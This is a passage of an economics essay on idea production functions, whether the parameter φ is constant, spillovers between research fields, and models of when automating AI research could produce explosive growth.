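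One objection is that the average patent may represent less innovation than it used to. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The steady link between patents and productivity partly answers this, because we would expect the link to weaken if firms had simply been filing more trivial patents. But if both steps were as strong as ever, growing research effort should have produced faster growth, and it didn't. Either something outside the two steps held growth back, or patents don't capture part of what happened.

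In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used US Census Bureau records of individual manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018 and found that the effect of research on a firm's output had risen sharply. Both the percentage gain in TFP from 1 percent more research and the extra output from an extra dollar of research increased.

Their explanation is that each firm's research has become more effective, but so has its rivals', and a rival's new product makes a firm's older ideas obsolete. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a firm has a stock of useful research worth 100. In the 1970s it might have added 15 a year and lost 10, so the stock grew by 5 percent. If it now adds 20 and loses 16, it finds ideas faster, but its stock grows by only 4 percent. Ando and colleagues find that a firm's productivity still rises with its research stock, but that faster obsolescence makes that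 stock grow more slowly.

Old ideas lose value as they become obsolete, and the idea production function leaves out this loss. Bloom and colleagues observe growth after such losses, so their β combines the difficulty of finding new ideas with the rate at which old ones lose value. If obsolescence has sped up, it explains some of the fall in research productivity that they attribute to new ideas getting harder to find.

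The returns that Ando and colleagues measure also differ from φ. They are a firm's gains from doing more research of its own, which depend mainly on λ and δ, while φ describes how everyone's accumulated knowledge affects the next discovery. A firm can also gain by taking customers from a competitor, which raises its own output but adds much less to the industry's. High and rising returns for individual firms are therefore consistent with falling research productivity in manufacturing as a whole.

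## Is φ constant? The assumption and the tests

Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the US economy is an average over 85 years, in which TFP doubled about twice. Applying it to the next 85 years assumes that φ is constant, so that the relationship between research and TFP growth will be the same over the next doublings of TFP as over the last two.

If φ is constant, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for a given percentage gain by the same factor. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, that factor is about 8.6. After ten doublings, a 1 percent gain in TFP would take about two billion times as much research as at the start (2^31). The data cover only two doublings, which is thin evidence that φ would stay constant over ten.

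### Why economists assume it

Balanced growth requires a constant φ. On a balanced growth path, β equals λn/g, where n is the growth rate of research effort. Since λ, n and g are fixed while A keeps rising, β must have the same value at every level of A.

This is a good reason to assume a constant φ in a model of steady growth, but it is evidence about research only if real economies are on balanced growth paths. The American economy has not been on one, because its share of researchers has been rising.

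Nothing in the nature of research requires φ to be constant either. Jones used the constant form in his 2004 chapter but wrote in its conclusion that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct". One discovery can solve many old puzzles, and he thought the decoding of the human genome might turn out to be an example. Progress can also stall for a long time, as it has in reducing the travel time from New York to San Francisco.

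A column on the economic research website VoxEU about Bloom and colleagues' findings acknowledges that a period when new ideas are hard to find may soon give way to decades when they are easy to find, though it considers history the safer guide. A constant φ rules out such a shift.

### Equations in which φ changes

In any equation that links new knowledge to existing knowledge, φ is the percentage by which Ȧ changes when A rises by 1 percent. Its value depends on the level of A unless the equation is a power function. The table compares four equations, all with constant research effort.

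| Equation | φ | What happens to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ȧ = k·A^φ | the same at every level | growth slows, stays steady or explodes, depending on φ |
| Ȧ = k·A·(1 − A/K) | starts near 1 and falls without limit | grows exponentially at first, then levels off at K |
| Ȧ = b | 0 at every level | rises by equal steps, so its growth rate fades to zero |
| Ȧ = k·A·log A | starts above 1 and falls towards 1 | outgrows every exponential but is finite on every date |

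The second equation has a ceiling, K. φ is 0.99 when technology is at 1 percent of its ceiling, 0.89 at 10 percent, 0 at 50 percent, and −8 at 90 percent. An economist who measured φ early on would conclude that Romer was nearly right and would see no sign of the ceiling. A power function can't represent this case. As Ord points out, diminishing returns in the standard model can slow technological growth but never stop it.

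The fourth equation is Ord's own example of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. To see why it behaves like this, write the equation as Ȧ = f(A). Technology needs a time of dA/f(A) to climb a small distance dA, so the time it needs to pass every finite level is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If f(A) is A^1.5, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. If f(A) is A·log A, doublings also get faster, but not fast enough for the total to be finite.

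In the next table, both equations start with technology growing 10 percent a year and φ at 1.5. Levels are multiples of the starting level.

| Year | Constant φ of 1.5 | Ȧ = k·A·log A | φ in the A·log A equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 16.0 | 9.34 | 1.24 |
| 20 | no finite value | 31.1 | 1.18 |
| 40 | – | 354,000 | 1.07 |

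After ten years the two levels are less than 10 percent apart, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After another ten years, one equation has broken down, while the other still gives many more years of fast growth. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period can't show whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on f(A) at levels of A nobody has observed.

Ord thinks A·log A could arise when its two factors have different causes. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to A·log A. He concedes that even mild fishing out or stepping on toes would spoil this result. The equation is more useful for showing the risks of extrapolation than for forecasting.

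### Ten million times as much research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the challenges society would face if AI sped up research, extrapolates unusually far from Bloom and colleagues' record for the US economy from 1930 to 2015, using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. In the scenario it calls conservative, AI systems come to match the combined research effort of all humans, and total research effort then grows fivefold every year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in all.

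A ten-million-fold rise in ten years is 23 doublings, compared with four and a half over about seventy years in Bloom and colleagues' data. By the paper's calculation, TFP would be about 50 times as high, which is more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Solving the equation in continuous time with the same values gives a multiple of about 33, or 280 years of progress.

The next table repeats the calculation with parameters that take different values outside the range in which economists have measured them. TFP initially grows by 1.25 percent a year in every case.

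| λ | β | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 280 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 151 |
| 0.375 | 2.4 | 103 |
| 0.375 | 4.8 | 63 |

The paper's main claim, that AI could drive a century of progress in a decade, still holds if β is doubled. It barely holds if λ is halved, and it fails if both changes are made. λ matters more here because research effort grows much more than technology does, so an error in λ compounds over 23 doublings of effort, while an error in β compounds over only about five doublings of TFP.

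These variations still keep the power function. In a footnote, which credits the point to Phil Trammell, the paper tries another form:

g = θ·ln S

Here S is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. The reasoning is that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that many can do at once. That would leave experiments that have to run one after another, where extra researchers would help little.

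The footnote sets the units of S so that the two forms agree today, with 1 percent more research effort raising growth by 0.75 percent in both. If we ignore fishing out, a ten-million-fold rise in effort multiplies the growth rate by about 178,000 under the power function, but by only 13 under the logarithm. With the logarithm, TFP growth would rise from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, just above the 15 percent required for a century of progress in a decade. The footnote acknowledges that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is added back.

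The paper still expects a century of progress in a decade, partly because fields with few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could raise the average even if medicine hardly sped up. That may be right, but it is an argument about how research works, and the historical values of λ and β can't support it because they are compatible with both equations.

### The ratio that has to stay constant

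In Bloom and colleagues' data, research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year on average. Even a fall of exactly 5 percent a year in every decade would not show that φ was constant. With λ at 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of technology, so φ is constant only if that ratio is.

| | Yearly fall in research productivity | Yearly growth of technology | β | φ |
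|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field 1, first 30 years | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Field 1, next 30 years | 5% | 1% | 5 | −4 |
| Field 2, first 30 years | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Field 2, next 30 years | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Research productivity falls at a steady rate in the first field, but φ drops sharply. In the second field, research productivity starts to fall half as fast as before, but φ does not change.

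A falling growth rate does not show that φ has changed, either. The OECD essay on ideas gives a simplified example in which constant research effort raises farmers' yields by the same number of bushels every year. Yield growth slows from 1.5 percent a year to 1.0 percent as yields rise by half, but φ is 0 throughout, because the same effort always adds the same amount.

The ratio β is hard to measure over short periods. Suppose research productivity falls by 3 percent a year and TFP grows by 0.6 percent, so β is 5. If true TFP growth could be 0.3 percentage points higher or lower, β could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10. Ten-year averages of TFP growth can easily be that far off, since recessions and booms also move TFP.

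Assuming the wrong value for λ can also make φ appear to change when it is constant. When λ is below 1, research productivity falls at the rate β·g + (1 − λ)·n, because stepping on toes adds to fishing out. Suppose that in some field φ is always −1, so β is 2, while λ is 0.5 and technology grows by about 1 percent a year. If research effort grows by 6 percent a year, research productivity falls by 5 percent a year. If growth in effort later slows to 2 percent, research productivity falls by 3 percent a year. An economist who assumed that λ was 1 would report that β had dropped from 5 to 3 and φ had risen from −4 to −2.

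### American research since 1950

Ha and Howitt's main evidence for product-line models was that American TFP growth held up while the growth of research effort fell to less than a third of its earlier rate. The same evidence can be used to test whether φ is constant. When growth is steady, β equals λn/g, so if n falls to a third and neither λ nor g changes, β must also fall to a third.

A rise in λ could explain this only if λ had tripled, say from 0.3 to 0.9. Slower hiring may have reduced duplication, but probably not enough to triple λ.

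Changes in the quality of researchers don't obviously explain the puzzle. Suppose, to use round numbers, that growth in research effort slowed from 6 percent to 2 percent a year. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of falling ability implies subtracting 1.2 points from each rate, which leaves 4.8 and 0.8 percent. The slowdown is then sixfold instead of threefold. Falling ability could explain the puzzle only if most of the fall came in the early decades, when research was expanding fastest.

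Spillovers are a better candidate, because researchers outside the five countries probably contributed more and more to the ideas that American firms used. If so, the research effort behind American growth slowed less than the count suggests, and β fell by less than a factor of three.

The slowdown may also have come later than a constant φ predicts. In Jones's model, the growth rate approaches its long-run value at a speed of about β·g. With β at 3.1 and TFP growth at 1.3 percent, half of any gap closes in about 17 years. TFP growth should therefore have weakened well before 2000, but it strengthened in the 1990s and weakened afterwards. A constant φ can fit this sequence only if something else, perhaps the spread of computers, raised growth temporarily.

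Ha and Howitt's and Kruse-Andersen's tests of competing theories also bear on whether φ is constant, because a drifting φ would break the long-run relationship that Jones's model implies between technology and research effort. Only Kruse-Andersen found evidence of that relationship. His longer series deserves more weight, but his result shows only that any drift in φ over 65 years was too small for the test to detect.

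### Equal steps instead of equal percentages

Another group of studies ignores research effort and looks only at the path of TFP. Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that TFP rises by equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, then tested this formally with US data from 1890 to 2022. (Callum Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, is a different person from Charles Jones.)

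American TFP has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. Its growth rate therefore fell from 2.5 percent a year to 1.25 percent after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and to 1 percent after 60. Callum Jones and colleagues fitted two models to data for 1947–1983 and projected them to 2019. The additive model, in which TFP rises by a constant amount each year, stayed close to the actual path. The exponential model, in which TFP grows at a constant rate, overshot it.

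The formal test gives the additive and exponential models weights that change with the accuracy of their ten-year forecasts. Both models let the trend drift, and the exponential model starts with a weight of 90 percent. Data up to 1960 hardly distinguish the two. From about 1980 the weight on the additive model is close to 100 percent, apart from a dip in the 2000s. It also ends up close to 100 percent when the trend can change only at a few estimated break dates. In a set of 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's.

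The forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises one statistical critique of Philippon's original paper: his additive (linear) model does better on recent data mainly because of how it treats random errors, and exponential models do better over longer periods. The models do treat errors differently, since random shocks grow with TFP in the usual exponential model but stay the same size in the additive one. Callum Jones and his co-authors partly answer the critique by comparing only the models' central forecasts, not the spread around them, and the additive model still does better.

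The test does not settle what φ is. Callum Jones and his co-authors write that their results suggest a φ "close to zero in the aggregate", which is correct if research effort has been constant. But if φ is 0 and research effort grows, the yearly steps should grow too. For the steps to stay equal while effort rises at the rate n, the two effects must cancel:

λn + φg = 0, so φ = −λn/g

They answer this kind of objection by saying that formal research spending captures only part of innovation. That is true, but then their estimate of φ depends on the unmeasured input having stayed constant.

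The table shows how much the implied φ depends on the choice of data. It sets λ to 1 and gives φ at three dates. The first row uses Bloom and colleagues' average growth of research effort, 4.3 percent a year. In the other two rows, this growth slows from 6 to 2 percent a year, round numbers chosen to reflect the threefold fall in Ha and Howitt's data.

| TFP and research effort | φ at the start | φ after 40 years | φ after 60 years |
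|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps; effort grows by 4.3% a year | −1.7 | −3.4 | −4.3 |
| Equal steps; growth of effort slows | −2.4 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Steady 1% growth; growth of effort slows | −5.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

φ has fallen, stayed roughly constant or risen, depending on the row. All three rows are defensible descriptions of post-war America. To tell from national data whether φ has been constant, we would have to settle how fast research effort and TFP have actually grown.

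Jones's model with a constant φ has not been ruled out either. If growth starts above its long-run rate, the model produces a falling growth rate, much like the additive model. But growth in Jones's model eventually settles at λn/β, whereas additive growth fades towards zero. Callum Jones and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't reject models in which TFP curves upwards only slightly. The National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper also makes a narrower claim, that US growth is "conditionally additive", and describes the international data only as consistent with this.

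### Breaks and very long periods

The equal yearly steps in TFP seen after the war do not go back to 1890. In units where TFP in 1890 is 1, Callum Jones and his co-authors estimate a yearly step of about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 from 1950. Robert Solow noticed a break at about 1930 in his 1957 study of American productivity. Philippon's longer series suggests earlier breaks, in the late 1600s and early 1800s.

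A break of this kind can produce two different values of φ from the same data. If we ignore research effort, φ is 0 within each period because the steps are equal. But average TFP was almost four times as high in the second period as in the first (about 5.4 against about 1.4), and the steps were 3.5 times as large, so comparing the two periods gives a φ of about 0.9. This may be why exponentials seem to fit better over longer stretches of history.

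The break around 1930 may have a cause other than a change in φ. Electricity and the combustion engine may have made every researcher more productive, which would be a rise in δ or a spillover from a few fundamental inventions. The growth of industrial laboratories would be a rise in research effort, but most data on research spending before the Second World War are missing, so economists can't check how much of the break it explains. Whatever the cause, a value of φ estimated from one period would not have predicted the next period's steps.

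The longest comparison covers more than ten thousand years. Jones describes models in which a small ancient population might take 1,000 years to find a new idea. The idea lets the population grow, and the larger population might find the next one in 800 years. In a version with φ constant and below 1, this feedback produces a very long stretch of slow growth, then an acceleration, then a levelling off in the twentieth century, as in the historical record.

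Ronald Lee's 1988 model produces a similar acceleration with φ equal to 1 and a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of population. The record therefore doesn't distinguish Lee's equation from a power function with φ below 1. It is also weak evidence, since zero growth before 1500 is an assumption in the income series that Jones plots.

### Computer chips

Chips are the easiest case to test, because the number of transistors per chip grew by about 35 percent a year throughout. With λ at 1, β in any period is the growth rate of research effort divided by 35 percent. For β to stay at about 0.2, research effort would have to grow by close to 7 percent a year in every period.

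Suppose instead that research effort grew by 9 percent a year in the first half of 1971–2014 and 4.6 percent in the second, with the same total growth. β would fall from 0.26 to 0.13 and φ would rise from 0.74 to 0.87. The number of doublings of transistors per doubling of research effort, λ/β, would then rise from 3.9 to 7.6. For a technology that grows this fast, small changes in φ have large effects on forecasts.

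The data on chip research are too rough to rule out such a shift. Bloom and colleagues had to infer part of the data from patents, and an error in one decade's figure would look like a change in φ. Lower λ would not explain a shift, because when growth is constant it reduces β by the same proportion in both halves. But a shift could be explained if the lasers, optics, chemicals and design software that chipmakers depend on improved faster in the second half, because chip companies would then have needed fewer extra researchers of their own to keep up the same pace.

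## One field or the whole economy

When economists estimate β for chips alone, chip research looks easier than it would be without outside help such as better lasers. When they estimate β for the whole economy, they count the laser makers' researchers in research effort and their discoveries in A. The two values of β therefore measure different things, and an economy can keep growing even if every field in it is fished out.

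### New fields in place of old ones

Suppose a team of constant size works on making light cheaper. If it spends thirty years on one kind of lamp, light per dollar rises by 20 percent in the first decade, 10 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third, or 39 percent in all. If it instead switches to a new kind of lamp each decade, and each new kind starts where the last one stopped, light per dollar rises by 20 percent every decade, or 73 percent in all. Research productivity measured by the price of light is then constant, even though it halves every decade for any single kind of lamp.

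For new fields to sustain growth in this way, they have to keep appearing without taking more and more research to open. They also have to make up a large enough share of the economy. A field that improves by 20 percent a year but accounts for 1 percent of spending adds only 0.2 percentage points to overall growth.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for the US economy, 3.1, includes whatever new fields added to TFP. New fields have therefore not appeared often enough or been large enough to keep US research productivity constant, though it might have fallen faster without them.

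### Help from other fields

Knowledge that crosses between fields can also keep an economy growing. To include it, we can add a term to the β form of the idea production function. For field 1, which gets help from field 2,

g₁ = δ₁·L₁^λ·A₁^(−β₁)·A₂^(η₁)

The new exponent, η₁ (eta), is the percentage by which field 1 grows faster when field 2's technology is 1 percent better. It measures the knowledge spillover from field 2 to field 1, and β₁ now measures how much harder progress gets in field 1 if field 2's technology stays the same.

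In an economy of ten similar fields, each with a β of 3, φ is −2 within each field. If one field doubled its stock of knowledge while the others stood still, the same researchers would add only a quarter as much each year. But if each field also benefits from knowledge in the other nine, with spillover exponents that add up to 2, the result is different when all ten double their knowledge together. Each field's growth rate then changes by a factor of 2^(−3+2), or one-half, so the economy as a whole behaves as if its β were 1.

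When all fields grow at the same rate, the economy's β is each field's β minus the sum of the spillovers that field receives. If the spillovers in this example added up to 3, the economy's β would be 0. Constant research effort would then sustain growth forever, as in Romer's model, even though every field was being fished out.

Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, build their main model this way. Researchers in each field draw on the knowledge of all fields, with exponents that add up to exactly 1. Progress in one field slows if that field runs ahead of the others, but the economy never slows if all fields advance together. Liu and Ma choose the sum of 1 because it gives growth that neither fades nor explodes. This is Romer's knife-edge assumption again, applied to a sum of exponents instead of a single one, and the patent data they use don't establish it. (They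 also work out a semi-endogenous version.)

The usual estimate of β for one field is affected by improvements in other fields over the same period, so it equals neither the field's β with the rest of the economy held fixed nor the economy's β. Comparing the 0.2 for chips with the economy's 3.1 is even harder because the units differ.

### Better machines without shared knowledge

One industry's research can raise growth in other industries even if no knowledge passes to them, because they buy its products. In *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2008), Ngai and Samaniego divide the American economy into 14 industries that make capital goods and one that makes non-durable consumer goods. They infer the equivalent of φ for each industry from how fast its quality-adjusted prices fell. The value is 0.96 for computers and office equipment, 0.57 for buildings and other structures,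 and −0.04 for non-durable goods.

So new knowledge in non-durables is very mildly fished out. Yet consumption per person grew by 2.2 percent a year in their data. Only about 0.8 points of that came from TFP growth in making the consumer goods themselves, and the other 1.4 came from better and cheaper capital goods, such as computers. In Jones's 1995 model, φ must be below 1 for the whole economy, whereas balanced growth in this model restricts only a weighted average across the capital goods industries.

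The φ values for separate industries are less informative than they look, because research effort in this model grows equally fast in every industry in the long run, so the industries with the fastest TFP growth automatically get the highest φ. Industries could also differ in λ, which measures how quickly extra research runs into diminishing returns. In a later version, *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2009) tested both explanations. When they assumed that differences in φ were the main reason some industries grew faster, the model wrongly predicted how much research each industry did. They concluded that differences in λ were the dominant cause. In the published article, which has the same title, Ngai and Samaniego (2011) trace differences in growth mainly to the conditions of research, including spillovers, diminishing returns and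 the use of capital in research, rather than to consumer demand.

### What patents reveal about spillovers

Most measurements of spillovers between fields use patent citations. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so citations roughly show where useful knowledge came from.

In their 2008 paper, Ngai and Samaniego counted how often patents in each of their 14 capital goods industries cited patents in the others. Patents in every industry mostly cited others from the same industry, so they judged the spillovers between industries small and set them to zero.

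Spillovers between fields look smaller when fields are defined more broadly. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, find that 75 percent of the citations a patent receives ten years after its invention come from the same category when the patent system is divided into 6 broad categories. Only 51 percent come from the same class when it is divided into 484 classes. An economist who merges several narrow fields into one broad field therefore counts some of the spillovers between them as part of the broad field's φ.

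Acemoglu and his co-authors then used data on 1.8 million US patents to test whether these links predict future inventions. From citations made between 1975 and 1994, they measured how much each field drew on every other field, and after how many years. They combined these measurements with the number of patents other fields had recently produced to predict each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004.

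Two fields show how the test works. Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray inventors took about a quarter of their outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings inventors relied about as much on miscellaneous chemicals. In the following decade, patenting grew much faster in miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measuring. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

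Across 36 fields, a 10 percent rise in the patenting predicted from other fields went with an 8 percent rise in actual patenting, or 8.5 percent after removing lasting differences between fields and changes common to all fields in a given year. With 353 narrower classes, the rise was only 3 to 4 percent. Each class drew mainly on about ten others, and the pattern of links changed little over twenty years. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that knowledge is "neither global" nor "local", meaning that inventors draw on some fields beyond their own but not on one common pool.

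This is good evidence that inventions in one field lead to inventions in others, but the coefficients are not estimates of η because the researchers left research effort out of their equation. If a breakthrough in lasers leads companies to hire more optical engineers, optics patents will rise even if each engineer is no more productive. In the idea production function, the extra hiring would be a rise in L. The results also depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data.

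Another possible explanation is that linked fields respond to the same events, such as a rise in government funding. Liu and Ma test this using 36 million patents from more than 40 patent authorities, sorted into 131 technology classes. To isolate increases in patenting that a shared event did not cause, they use tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. A field's patenting responded to earlier, tax-driven patenting in the fields it drew knowledge from, but not in the fields that drew knowledge from it. Knowledge flows would produce this one-way pattern, whereas a common cause would usually produce a response in both directions.

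Other studies find that links between fields help with forecasting. In *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) improved forecasts of a technology's patenting by 20 percent on average when they added information about its neighbours, and by 28 percent when they also knew the neighbours' future patenting.

*Technology networks* (2018) looks at groups of fields linked in loops, where each field gets help from another in the group. At the start of the data, fields in such groups patented about twice as much as the others, and by 2011 about ten times as much. Part of this gap may arise because fields with many patents have more chances to cite one another, and so to form loops. Loops can also change the long-run behaviour of growth.

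### When two fields form a loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such loops make growth explosive. Its model gives each field its own β and adds terms for the help each field gets from the others.

The case of two fields shows the main result. Call them software and chips. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. With constant research effort in both fields, the equations are

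g₁ = k₁·A₁^(−β₁)·A₂^(η₁) for software

g₂ = k₂·A₂^(−β₂)·A₁^(η₂) for chips

Here k₁ and k₂ are constants. The growth rate of g₁ is η₁·g₂ − β₁·g₁, so progress in software speeds up if the help from chips outweighs software's own diminishing returns:

g₂/g₁ > β₁/η₁

Similarly, progress in chips speeds up if

g₂/g₁ < η₂/β₂

Both fields can speed up at once only if there is room between these limits, which means that β₁/η₁ has to be smaller than η₂/β₂. Multiplying out gives the condition for explosive growth:

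β₁·β₂ < η₁·η₂

Suppose that β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, and that both spillovers are 0.5. Growth is explosive because the product of the spillovers, 0.25, is greater than the product of the two β values, 0.2. Both fields speed up as long as chips improve between 2 and 2.5 times as fast as software. The ratio moves into this range and settles at about 2.14, because a field that improves too fast relative to the other slows down.

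Neither field could do this alone, because φ is below 1 in both (0 for software and 0.8 for chips). But a 1 percent improvement in chips eventually raises software by η₁/β₁, or 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in software eventually raises chips by η₂/β₂, or 2.5 percent. An initial 1 percent improvement in chips therefore leads to a further 1.25 percent improvement in chips. With more than two fields, all the loops through the network must be added up, and the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of ratios η/β exceeds 1.

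The next table shows what happens with weaker and stronger spillovers. The two β stay at 1 and 0.2, and research effort is constant. Software starts out improving by 10 percent a year, and chips start at the ratio to software that each pair settles on.

| Spillover in each direction | Product of the spillovers | Software growth after 25 years | Software growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
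| 0.2 | 0.04 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 20% | no finite value |

Software would reach an infinite level in 140 years with a spillover of 0.5 and would never reach one with a spillover of 0.4, but the results are similar for the first 25 years. Even a spillover too weak to cause an explosion slows the decline a great deal.

### Two errors from studying one field alone

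Economists who ignore spillovers can overstate a field's own returns to research. Take a field in which λ and β are both 1, so its true returns, λ/β, are 1. Its research effort grows by 50 percent a year, and it gets help, with a spillover of 0.5, from another field that improves by 37 percent a year. When growth is steady,

β₁·g₁ = λ·n₁ + η₁·g₂ = 50 + 0.5 × 37 = 68.5 percent

An economist who divided the field's growth by the growth of its research effort would get 68.5/50, or 1.37. This error is serious if the field is AI software because, as a later section explains, fully automated software research accelerates on its own with fixed computing only if its returns, r, are above 1. The estimate of 1.37 would imply accelerating progress, but the true value is exactly 1.

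The error also makes ordinary forecasts wrong. If research effort started growing by 100 percent a year and the other field kept its old pace, the economist would forecast long-run growth of 137 percent, but actual growth would be 118.5 percent.

The other error is to ignore feedback between fields. Even someone who correctly measured returns of 1 might treat progress in the helping field as fixed or leave it out. If software also helps chips, faster progress in software speeds up progress in chips, which speeds up software again. In the table above, software's growth rate falls to 1.7 percent after 50 years when it is forecast alone, but rises to 15.6 percent with two-way spillovers of 0.5.

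Overstating returns makes explosive growth look more likely than it is, while missing a feedback loop between fields makes it look less likely. The errors could cancel, but economists have no reason to assume they do. Avoiding both errors requires data on the fields that contribute to the one being studied and an estimate of the spillovers in each direction.

### Calibrating the loops

Davidson and his co-authors use their model to ask how much AI would have to automate before growth became explosive. AI creates new feedback loops because it can do research, including research on better AI. Their calibration combines the loops across the whole economy. A later section covers how automation offsets a high β.

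It uses three values of λ/β: about 1 for AI software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for TFP in the rest of the economy. The last two come from Bloom and colleagues' data. The table shows how much more AI labour a 1 percent rise in the supply of AI labour eventually produces if AI does a share f of the tasks in every kind of work.

| Work that AI partly automates | Effect | Extra AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | AI systems get more done on the same chips | 1 × f percent |
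| Chip research | each dollar buys more computing | 5 × f percent |
| Production of goods and services | the economy can afford more chips | 1 × f percent |
| Research in the rest of the economy | higher TFP, so the economy can afford more chips | about 0.5 × f percent |

The last figure is 0.32 divided by labour's share of income (about 0.6), because higher TFP also leads companies to invest in more capital. The four effects add up to about 7.5 × f percent. If this is more than 1 percent, each increase in AI labour produces a larger one, and growth is explosive. This happens when f is above 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

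Automating 20 percent of the tasks in chip research alone would be enough, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. Software research alone would have to be fully automated. Automating research in the rest of the economy would not be enough by itself, because its effect is below 1 even at full automation.

Automation has large effects well before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

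The result depends heavily on the returns of 5 for chips, which make up two-thirds of the total and are open to the first of the two errors. The 5 is the ratio of 35 percent yearly growth in transistors to 6.8 percent growth in chip research. If the lasers, chemicals and other outside technologies improved by 5 percent a year and the spillover from them was 0.5, the true β for chips would be (6.8 + 2.5)/35, or 0.27, and returns would fall from 5 to about 3.8. The result would be weaker but would still hold, with the threshold rising from 13 to 16 percent of tasks everywhere, or from 20 to 27 percent of chip research alone.

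Davidson and his colleagues say their result describes what is possible. They note that physical limits on building computing capacity could delay explosive growth, and that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the infinite value. The threshold concerns the share of all tasks in the economy that AI performs, including physical work. A high share in programming makes up for a low one in chip factories only if the weighted total passes 1.

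### Bottlenecks

The model's most important simplification is how it combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues assume a Cobb-Douglas function, in which a large increase in some tasks can make up for a lack of progress in others. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks in a research project and AI labour becomes 1,000 times as abundant, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4. Another thousandfold rise in AI labour multiplies output by about 4 again.

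Many projects don't work like this. Suppose the steps of a drug trial have to happen one after another, and AI can do steps that take up 20 percent of the time. Making AI 1,000 times as fast removes almost all of that 20 percent, but the other 80 percent remains, so the trial goes only 1.25 times as fast. Another thousandfold improvement makes almost no difference.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a 2026 model of economic growth around such weak links. As AI labour becomes abundant, each additional 1 percent of it raises output by a smaller percentage, and AI-driven growth fades. In the drug trial, that gain starts at 0.2 percent and is close to zero after the first thousandfold improvement. The table of loops holds this gain constant.

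Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks of this kind are important in the economics of AI. They reply that AI can also take over new tasks, and that if it does so fast enough, growth can still be explosive.

In the drug trial, if AI does the steps it takes over almost instantly, the trial's speed depends only on how much of the original work humans still do. The trial goes twice as fast when they do half of that work and 10 times as fast when they do a tenth. For it to speed up by 10 percent every year, the human share has to shrink by about 9 percent a year, from 80 percent at the start to 31 percent after 10 years and 12 percent after 20. For the rate of improvement to keep rising, the human share has to shrink by a larger percentage each year. Reaching the 13 percent threshold is therefore not enough for explosive growth in an economy with strong bottlenecks. AI must also keep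 taking over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate.

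## When old knowledge stops being useful

The idea production function adds new knowledge to A every year and never removes any. In practice, knowledge can lose its usefulness in at least three ways. Some stops working, as when microbes become resistant to an antibiotic. Some is replaced by something better, as when a new computer program drives an older one off the market. And some keeps researchers on an approach that turns out to be a dead end.

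### Research that only makes good a loss

Insects evolve resistance to the insecticides that farmers spray on them, so chemists must keep finding new ones just to hold crop yields where they are. To allow for this, we can subtract a loss from the idea production function:

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^φ − d·A

Here d is the share of its technology that a field would lose each year if research stopped. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

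g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β) − d

If g and d are both constant, leaving out d does not affect the estimate. The term δ·L^λ·A^(−β) equals g + d, so it is also constant, which requires λn = βg, as before. The estimate is wrong when growth slows down or speeds up, or when d changes.

Suppose a constant number of plant breeders work on a crop for 20 years. Yield growth falls steadily from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, and yields rise by 35 percent in total. The table shows what φ would be under three assumptions about the loss. "Gross growth" is g + d, the growth that research produces before the loss.

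| Yearly loss without research | Gross growth at the start | Gross growth at the end | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 2.3 | −1.3 |
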